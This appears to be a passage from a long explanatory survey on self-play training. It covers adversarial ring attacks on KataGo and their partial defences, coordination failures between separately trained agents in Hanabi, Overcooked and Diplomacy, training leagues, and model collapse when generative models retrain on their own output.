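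Each new defender could beat all the earlier adversaries with at least 16 visits of search per move. In most rounds it lost to the next adversary, at least when it searched little. The ninth adversary won 42% of its games against the final defender even when the defender used 65,536 visits.

All nine adversaries attacked rings. They differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. To a person these are minor variations, and someone who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against the rest, but the network had to learn them more or less one at a time. Under the optimistic hypothesis, fixing one weakness should also fix similar ones, which mostly did not happen here.

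The researchers also trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on ring attacks, but it still learned one. Using less than 5% of the computation spent training the defender, it won 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. A second new attacker won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore protected the defender against new attackers when it searched deeply, though the ninth adversary shows that a better attack existed.

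### Are convolutional networks to blame?

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested how this could lead them to misjudge a ring of stones. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties. This works if the group has ends, but in a ring the total would come back to where it started and the network would count the same liberties again, so a ring that is about to be captured would look safe.

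There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu found that breaking the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues broke a ring in a real position by changing the colour of one stone. This hardly affected the true state of the game but greatly changed the evaluations of many KataGo networks.

The second part of Wu's explanation is that large, vulnerable rings are rare, probably occurring in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that fails only on rings is right nearly all the time, so training does little to replace it with a more complicated one. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main cause.

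Tseng and colleagues tested the first part by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information directly with every other. They trained it from scratch on self-play games. They estimate that it matched the best humans at 32,768 visits and surpassed them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

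It had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat it with a ring, which he found easier than beating the repaired KataGo networks.

The weakness therefore does not depend on convolution. Convolution may still make it worse, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They doubt that a slightly deeper one would, because theirs misjudged a ring even on an 11×11 board, where distances are shorter. *ResTNet* (2024), a concurrent study they mention, found that a hybrid of the two designs handled ring positions better than a convolutional network but still made mistakes.

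### Self-play, or learned evaluators in general?

The transformer result leaves two main suspects, the self-play training and neural networks as such.

Several findings point to self-play as a source of the weakness. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it got stronger, and the weakness showed no sign of going away with more training. The same happened to a small convolutional network trained for comparison. If self-play exposed a program's mistakes, the weakness should have shrunk. The programs may have become more vulnerable partly because stronger players make fewer unnecessary defensive moves, and some of those moves happen to save the ring.

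The passing trick also seems to work because KataGo lacked practice against it. The adversary's own network, which was trained on many such games, predicted a 98.6% chance of winning when the true rate was 98.8%. A much smaller network than KataGo's could therefore learn to judge these positions, as long as its training games included them.

Lack of practice doesn't fully explain the failures, however. In the nine-round experiment, the defender played almost a fifth of its games against ring attackers and still failed against new variants. An amateur, by contrast, can learn the general idea from a short explanation. This suggests that the networks generalise poorly from the examples they get, which could happen with any source of data.

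Neither team ran the experiment that would separate the two explanations, which is to compare a self-play program with a superhuman Go program trained in another way. Every superhuman program they attacked themselves had learned by AlphaZero-style self-play. A network trained on human games is the natural candidate for the comparison, but it might not settle the question. According to Wu, a notable ring appears in top professional play only once every few years, so such a network would rarely see one either. If it also failed, the cause would be a lack of rings in the data, whether people or self-play had produced it.

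Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that train against a wider range of opponents, and a method that approximates equilibrium play in the board game Stratego. They did not test either in Go.

### How much the defences achieved

Every defended program still lost to some new attack, but the attacks differed considerably in how much computing power they required and how much search they could overcome.

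| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
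| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares use Tseng and colleagues' estimates of training compute. Their estimate for KataGo is higher than the earlier one and would lower the original ring attack's share from 14% to 10%. The transformer's share is so large because the transformer had little training and its attacker started from an adversary that had already had a lot. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

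One reply to the attacks is that making them require more compute counts as progress, since no Go program can be perfect. This argument has some merit. The original adversary needed about 1,200 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor) to win 94% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took about 3,700 GPU-days in total and won 75% of games.

The shares in the table also make the attackers look more efficient than they were, because most of KataGo's training went into playing Go well, not into defence. The nine-round defence added about 6,600 GPU-days of compute, including the compute for the adversaries it needed. The fresh attacker's 1,401 GPU-days were about a fifth of that, compared with the 5% in the table.

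After each of KataGo's repairs, the researchers trained an existing ring adversary further instead of starting from scratch. This took about 1,150 GPU-days for the May 2023 network, 1,100 for December 2023 and 290 for May 2024, while the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%. Better settings probably explain some of the drop in compute. Still, the optimistic hypothesis predicts that attackers will need steadily more effort, and there is little sign of that after three repairs.

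Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and that the bottleneck is finding the attacks. In May 2024, after these tests, the KataGo project began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack.

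Another reply is that the attackers had unusual access, because they could query a frozen copy of the victim as often as they liked. The owner of a private system could prevent that, but doing so offers little protection against the original ring attack, since Pelrine needed only game records and players beat the closed program FineArt. Restricting access matters more for some of the later attacks. Pelrine made the gift attack work against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits, and needed more than 20 attempts to copy the December 2023 ring attack at 512. The larger ring was easier and worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits.

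Attacks developed against one defended program can also work against other programs. The ninth adversary from the nine-round experiment had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but it beat that network in 36% of games at 4,096 visits.

KataGo's repaired networks are still superhuman at ordinary Go, and the nine-round defender lost only about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits. The ring attack hardly matters to someone who wants a practice partner. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness in the three years between KataGo's release and their attack, although professionals used the program throughout.

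## Unfamiliar partners and varied opponents

Exposing KataGo's weaknesses took a purpose-built attacker, but in cooperative games, self-trained agents can fail even with partners who are trying to help them.

### Why the guarantee disappears

In a simple coordination game, two players each press left or right at the same moment without talking. Both score 1 if they choose the same button and 0 otherwise. If a player's partner presses left with probability $q$, pressing left scores $q$ on average and pressing right scores $1-q$. Suppose two agents train together and start out pressing left 51% of the time. Pressing left then scores slightly higher, so training makes both agents do it more often. This increases its advantage, and eventually they always press left. A pair that starts at 49% ends up always pressing right. Every agent scores 1 with its own training partner. But if researchers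 train many pairs separately and then mix them, only about half of the mixed pairs match, so the average score is 0.5, the same as if the agents pressed at random.

Always-left and always-right are both Nash equilibria, since neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy secures at least the value of the game against every opponent, so it would not matter which one a player had learned. In the button game, an equilibrium strategy is only good with a partner who learned the same one. Longer training cannot fix this, because each pair already has a perfect score. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) points out that self-play guarantees nothing about cooperation with people, even with infinite compute. Its clearest example is that agents that learned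 to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) notes that an opponent's blunder in a zero-sum game can only help the agent, whereas a partner's blunder hurts both players, especially if the agent's plan relied on perfect play.

The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The gap between agents' average score with their own copies and their average cross-play score measures how much they depend on private conventions. In the button game, the gap is 0.5.

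### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which partners build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints about colour and rank. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve two-player agents by self-play, using four network designs with three random seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another.

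The agents had developed private codes. One agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game. What one player hints as blue may look red to the other, so no single colour can carry a secret meaning. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest joint score $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

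$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Suppose two players must choose the same one of ten levers, where nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and two separately trained players then match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever, because it is the only one that relabelling cannot confuse with another, and earns 0.9 with any partner trained the same way. It can't help in the two-button game, where nothing distinguishes the buttons.

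| Training in Hanabi | Score with own copy | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the network predicts whether each card is safe to play or discard. It helped more than Other-Play did on its own, probably because it ties the agents' moves to facts about the cards. The agents' scores with copies of themselves are almost identical in all four rows, so those scores alone give no reason to prefer one method to another.

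Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This is a small test with non-expert players, but Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

Other-Play needs people to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and it blocks only codes that depend on those labels. One agent trained this way still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 points in three-player Hanabi with their own copies but only 17.36 in cross-play. Agents trained with the paper's own method, which at its first level teaches them to play without conventions, scored 20.52 with their own copies and 20.41 in cross-play. This almost closed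 the gap, but their score with their own copies was more than three points lower than that of Other-Play agents.

A common worry about such tests is that all the agents come from one team's code, whereas real partners would come from different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this for Other-Play in a cooperative game called Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026). They trained 22 variants of the program with eight seeds each and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for developers who agree on a training method, but the study covered only one game and one method and included no human partners.

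### Stubborn cooks

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering onion soup. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of three, and agents trained with a simple model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, then trained the human model to imitate half of the games and used the other half to train a separate model for testing.

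Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than both other agents. The researchers excluded 41 games, mostly because players were provoking the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, its advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

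In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in a particular direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people's ability to adapt made the self-play agents look better than they were, since the gap had been larger with a simulated human who could not adapt.

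### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy allows a cleaner comparison because it has both a two-player and a seven-player version. In the full game, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and they need temporary allies to get far. In the "no-press" form they cannot talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves. A player can order a unit to support an ally's attack, but the support works only if it matches the ally's order exactly.

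Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play without human data. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance. However, an agent trained only to beat DORA won 90.5% of games against it. This result is not directly comparable to the attacks on KataGo, because a fixed player is easier to exploit when both sides move at once, but it also shows a large weakness in a program whose average play is superhuman.

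In the seven-player game, the average score is 14.3%. One DORA agent playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%. Agents from two separate DORA training runs also scored below average when one played against six copies of the other, at 3.2% and 7.5%, apparently because each run had produced a different way of coordinating.

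The researchers also applied much the same learning method to networks already trained on human games. This agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. Human data had therefore led the agent to conventions that work with human-like players. These are more useful in practice, but they did not make the agent robust to partners in general.

Starting from human data is not enough by itself, because self-play gradually moves the agent away from human conventions. The 2022 program, Diplodocus, therefore keeps a fixed anchor throughout training. A network $\tau$ imitates human players, and the program models each player as maximising

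$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here $u$ is the expected score and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the strategy $\pi$ departs from the human one. Lowering $\lambda$ shifts the strategy from human-like play to play that mostly pursues the score. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of $\lambda$ values but mostly plays with a low one itself. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from others without copying human mistakes.

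In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, the two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants that played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is clear. In tests against a fixed mix of programs, an agent that used human data only as a starting point scored 15%, close to DORA's 13%, while both versions of Diplodocus scored at least 28%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the anchor during training and play.

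### Training with varied partners

The other remedy is to vary the training partners. Just adding more may not help, because agents that train together to cooperate have a strong incentive to adopt the same convention. Carroll and colleagues' population of three did no better with people than ordinary self-play, and Hu and colleagues also tried a population in Hanabi without success.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* by training the partners separately. Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 agents, each in its own self-play run, and saves each one at the start, halfway to its final score, and at the end. It then freezes all 96 versions and trains a new agent to cooperate with them. Partners from different runs have different conventions, and the early versions resemble beginners.

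The fictitious co-play agent cooperated better in *Overcooked* when its training partners included early, less skilled versions. Paired with a model of a human player, it averaged 10.6 deliveries, compared with 4.7 when it trained without those versions. With partners that moved at random, the average fell from 8.6 to 1.0 when the early versions were left out of training. In a study with 114 people, the agent outperformed agents trained through self-play, with an ordinary population, or with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner.

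In the earlier *Overcooked* study, Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that their human model helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. Strouse and colleagues weakened that conclusion by getting better results from varied partners built without human data. However, they had only five recorded human games per kitchen for their comparison agent, and half of those went into the model used for testing. More human data might have reversed the ranking.

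Fictitious co-play requires training 32 partners before the main agent, and Strouse and colleagues warn that complex games might need unrealistically many. The partners differ in skill and habits but not in preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes including partners with various preferences, even ones that lower the score.

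Another approach trains deliberately for different conventions instead of relying on random seeds to produce them. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, and only the agent trained this way beat the average score people got with an expert human partner. *CooT* (2025) instead trains agents to adapt to a new partner from what they observe during play, which would reduce the need to anticipate every kind of partner.

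### Leagues and exploiters

In competitive games, varied opponents protect against rock-paper-scissors cycles. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how it trained in a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents are meant to become strong players, main exploiters play only against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. The exploiters periodically restart from a network that imitates human players, so that they keep finding different strategies.

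AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), it reached that level only when training began with human demonstrations. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) adds that imitating humans also makes strategies more varied in training leagues like AlphaStar's, so some of the variety in its league came from people.

Training a league takes a lot of computation. DeepMind reports training what appears to be an early version of its league for 14 days, with 16 specialised chips per agent and up to 200 years of game time for each. A later StarCraft II program, described in *TStarBot-X* (2020), trained for 57 days and played 25.7 million matches. Of the 583 agents it produced, 452 were exploiters.

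*TStarBot-X* also notes that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agent as training went on. This could mean that the main agent had few weaknesses left, or that the exploiters restarted too often to find the difficult ones. The second explanation is plausible because, in Go, KataGo's repaired networks beat the original attacker and then lost to attackers that had trained for longer. A league's internal results show how well its main agent resists the exploiters it has met, but it could do much worse against the best possible exploiter.

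Researchers have begun to apply this idea to language-model self-play. When a single model both writes and solves problems, its own success rate serves as the measure of difficulty. In the single-model baseline of *PopuLoRA* (2026), this led to a stable state where both roles earned rewards easily and the problems stopped getting harder. *PopuLoRA* trains separate groups of teachers and students, and rewards each teacher according to how a student does on its problems. The teachers kept making the problems harder. The students solved fewer of them during training than the single model solved of its own, but did better on outside benchmarks. This method requires training several models. Because the benchmarks measure average performance, it remains unclear whether the students also have fewer blind spots.

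### What a change of partner reveals

The *Overcooked* experiments give good evidence that the cooperative failures come from the choice of training partners. Strouse and colleagues more than doubled the score with the human model by changing only the partners, keeping the learning algorithm, network design and reward the same.

Conventions are arbitrary, so separate training runs tend to settle on different ones. A developer can therefore easily detect reliance on a partner's conventions by training the same system twice and swapping partners. Swapping opponents would have been much less informative in Go, because KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudge rings of stones and don't normally try to build them against each other.

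An agent's success with partners from separate training runs is less informative than its failure, because separate runs can still share habits that people lack. The self-play agent that the board-game club tried had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, more than twice its score with people.

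## What happens when generative models train on their own output

In Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy, the rules determine the score of every finished game, however strange the players' habits become. A generative model, which produces text or images resembling its training data, can retrain on its own output without any such score. Each generation of the model then learns only from what the previous one happened to produce, and errors build up.

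### A shrinking bell curve

The effect appears even in a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is described by two numbers: its mean $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$, which measures its spread. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ values from a Gaussian and fits a new one to them, using their average $\bar{x}$ as the mean and their average squared distance from $\bar{x}$ as the variance. The researcher then draws $n$ values from the fitted curve, fits again, and repeats.

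The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because $\bar{x}$ always lies in the middle of the sample, while the true mean usually lies a little to one side. The expected squared distance from the true mean is $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma^2/n$ of that comes from the gap between $\bar{x}$ and $\mu$. The fit leaves this part out, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

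With $n = 100$, the expected variance falls by 1% per round, and about 37% of it is left after 100 rounds.

Half of all runs end with less than about 13% of the original variance, and the average is higher only because the variance stays large in a minority of runs. The usual correction, dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, keeps the average variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any single run still goes to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for defining collapse by what happens in one run, since a developer trains only one sequence of models.

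Larger samples slow this process. With a million values per round, the variance takes about 10,000 rounds to fall by 1%. But the variance also shrinks, whatever the sample size, because programs often favour typical outputs when they generate data. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) restates a result by Alemohammad and colleagues in which this bias multiplies the expected variance by a factor $\lambda$ every round. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, only 35% of the variance is left after ten rounds.

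### How rare events disappear

Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training data, and an event has a probability of 0.001, like the insurer's two-accident claims. The chance that 1,000 samples from the model don't include the event is again about 37%, or $0.999^{1000}$. If they don't include it, then under full replacement, where each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the event has a probability of zero in every later generation.

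If the event survives the first round, its frequency still drifts at random. It might appear twice in one dataset, once in the next and then not at all. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. Common events drift too, but their frequencies start much further from zero.

A larger dataset is less likely to miss this event, but it can still miss rarer ones. An event with a probability of one in a million has the same 37% chance of being absent from a million samples. At any dataset size, the events at risk are those expected to appear only a few times.

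A model that loses such an event fails every time it occurs, but the failure is easy to miss because the average score barely changes. More training of the same kind can't fix this, because the model no longer generates any examples of the event. In Gizmodo, Ilia Shumailov similarly described the early stage of collapse as a loss of performance on minority data.

A real neural network generalises from its examples, so it can give some probability to events missing from its training data, which may bring a lost event back. It also adds errors of its own. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three sources of error: finite samples, limits on what the network can represent, and imperfect training. We therefore can't predict from the arithmetic alone how quickly a real model loses rare events, or which ones it loses.

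### Collapse in text and images

In the best-known experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used Wikipedia text and OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* reports that nine more generations followed the first. Given a passage about church architecture, the last generation kept repeating a phrase about black-tailed jackrabbits.

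The measured decline was milder than this example suggests. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined the results in the 2023 preprint. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, first rose and then fell back, levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations mostly produced text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but they also began to produce some that it would never have generated, so the model had become both narrower and less accurate. According to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, adding even 10% real data significantly reduced the decline.

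Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in images. In one version of their experiment, they trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces, and then repeatedly on the same photographs plus its own output. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

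### Keeping the real data

Most of the early experiments discarded the real data after the first round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead kept the real data and added each model generation's output to it. They pretrained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was model-generated.

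The model in each generation produced a new dataset as large as the original. The next model trained only on that dataset under replacement, or on the original and all the datasets produced since under accumulation. The table gives each model's loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
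| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same model, cautious sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

A loss of 1.82 is equivalent to choosing among about 6 equally likely tokens, 2.91 to about 18, and 9.85 to about 19,000. Cautious sampling means sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which makes likely tokens even more likely. It made replacement far more damaging, as the $\lambda$ in the Gaussian example would suggest, but made almost no difference under accumulation.

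Accumulated datasets are also larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether size alone explained the result. They replaced all the data each time but let the synthetic dataset grow to the same size. The small GPT-2 model's loss in the fourth generation was 2.18, better than the 2.39 from ordinary replacement but still much worse than the 1.74 from accumulation. Keeping the older data therefore helped more than increasing the dataset's size.

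Linear regression shows why. Suppose a quantity $y$ depends on $d$ inputs through fixed weights, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A researcher estimates the weights from $n$ examples. The fitted model then produces new values of $y$ for the same inputs, again with noise, and the next model learns from those. After $t$ rounds, the expected error is

$$E_t^{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\; t \qquad\qquad E_t^{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

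Dohmatob and colleagues derived the formula for replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived the one for accumulation. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of error. Under accumulation, the data from round $i$ make up $1/i$ of the pool when they are added, so their noise moves the estimate $1/i$ as much as under replacement and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total squared error therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. The next table takes the first model's error as 1.

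| Round | Replacement | Replacement with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

The Gaussian example changes in the same way. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that under accumulation the expected variance settles at

$$\sigma_0^2\;\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

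which for $n = 100$ is 98.4% of the original. Round $t$ now shrinks the expected variance by a factor of $1 - 1/(nt^2)$, so nearly all the loss comes in the first few rounds.

Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of following instructions. Because training on all the accumulated data takes more compute each round, they also tested keeping all the data but training each model on a random subset of fixed size. In five settings, including small-scale language-model pretraining, the error was higher than under accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

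A bounded average error doesn't guarantee that rare features survive, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with celebrity photographs shows. Under replacement, their image model ended up generating a single face. Under accumulation, the error rose slowly and the faces still varied in major ways, but the model apparently stopped generating glasses and accessories. It could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but a model that trains only on its own output would have no more examples of glasses to train on.

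### More data, but no improvement

The regression result looks less encouraging compared with the alternatives. The first model, which trained only on real data, has an error of 1. Accumulating synthetic data raises this to as much as 1.64, so stopping after the first round would have been better. Collecting new real data each round would have brought the error down towards zero.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a reason why a model's own samples don't help. If the model fits its data pool perfectly, adding its own samples doesn't change the pool's proportions, so the next model is the same. The samples also dilute any real data added later. Adding 100 new real examples to a pool of 900 moves the model 10% of the way towards the real distribution. If the developer first adds 1,000 of the model's own samples, the same 100 examples move it only 5% of the way.

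Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, consider a less favourable case, in which the synthetic data contain a consistent error. They again use linear regression, but the synthetic examples follow slightly wrong weights. Let $p$ be the synthetic share of the training data and $c^2$ the average squared difference between the synthetic and true answers. With many more examples than inputs, the error is about

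$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

More data reduces the error from random noise, which averages out, but not the error from the synthetic examples, which all share the same mistake. Past a certain point, enlarging the dataset without changing its synthetic share brings almost no improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse.

They warn in their abstract that a synthetic share of 1% can cause it. This is true in the limit, but the formula shows how small the effect can be. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$ and $c^2 = 1$, the error can't fall below 0.25 when half the data is synthetic. When 1% is synthetic, the lower bound is 0.0001, and the first term doesn't get that low until the dataset has a million examples.

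The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original stories and stories generated by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment showed only a delay. In networks trained to read handwritten digits, the improvement did level off.

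They also tried more careful ways of mixing real and synthetic data. When real data are plentiful, the best weight for the synthetic examples is close to zero. Repeatedly retraining on a mixture restores the benefit of larger datasets, but the result is still worse than training on the real data alone.

Kazdan and colleagues found that adding a small amount of synthetic data reduced the error on real test data when real data were scarce, but adding any amount increased it when real data were plentiful. They suggest that in one experiment, which estimated a smooth curve from scattered points, the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. This fits the formula's two terms, since with few real examples most of the error comes from having too little data, and a modest systematic error may be worth accepting.

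### Eight meanings of "collapse"

These results seem contradictory partly because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. The table compares each definition with the experiments and theory above.

| What "collapse" means | Under replacement | When real data remain |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | Yes, in small language models with cautious sampling | No, in the same models |
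| Error rises at all, compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes in regression and face images, no in the TinyStories experiment |
| Error grows without limit | Yes, in regression | No, in regression |
| Variance shrinks to zero | Yes, in the Gaussian example | No, in the Gaussian example |
| Additional data help less | Yes | Yes, if the synthetic share stays above zero and the synthetic data are flawed |
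| Major groups in the data vanish or blur together | Yes, in face images | No, in face images |
| Rare cases vanish | Yes | Partly, in face images |
| The model produces things absent from the real data | Yes, in Wikipedia text | Unclear |

Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from their face images that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph, saw the error level off, and concluded that accumulating data avoids collapse. The two teams agree about what happened to the images but define collapse differently. The first counted any increase in error as collapse, while the second counted only an increase without limit.

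A single paper can also use "collapse" in more than one sense. The 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues defines early collapse as losing rare cases and late collapse as blending distinct groups. It also proves that the error of the repeatedly fitted Gaussian grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean drifting from its true value, which is a different problem from losing rare cases, although the variance also shrinks. By the preprint's definitions, the OPT-125m results look fairly mild. They count as collapse mainly because the model began to write things that the original never would have.

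Researchers disagree about the facts of whether rare cases survive and how quickly they disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues use the model that copies frequencies to estimate how many rounds pass before only one outcome remains. The expected number is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of its variety. They conclude that, with the amount of text now available, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

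That is a good reason to doubt that models will soon produce nothing but gibberish, but it is weak evidence about blind spots. In the same simple model, an event that should occur about once per dataset has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds, however large the dataset is. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss of rare cases and say its size and speed are unclear. They also note that the theory comparing replacement with accumulation deals with average error and had not yet covered other kinds of collapse.

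Research on images gives another reason to look beyond the usual measures. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Under replacement, the models at first produced new images, but after several rounds they only copied their training images. The starting sets ranged from 1,024 to 32,768 images. The change came later with larger sets, and the model trained on the smallest set copied from the start.

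Variance was a poor guide to this decline because the generated images still covered roughly the same overall range, even as they gathered in many tight clusters. A measure of how tightly the images were packed predicted copying much better.

### Fresh data and networks of models

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, work out how quickly fresh real data remove old errors. In their set-up, a share $\alpha$ of each round's training data is new and real, and the latest model generates the rest. When the errors in each round are small, the total error after $N$ rounds is roughly proportional to

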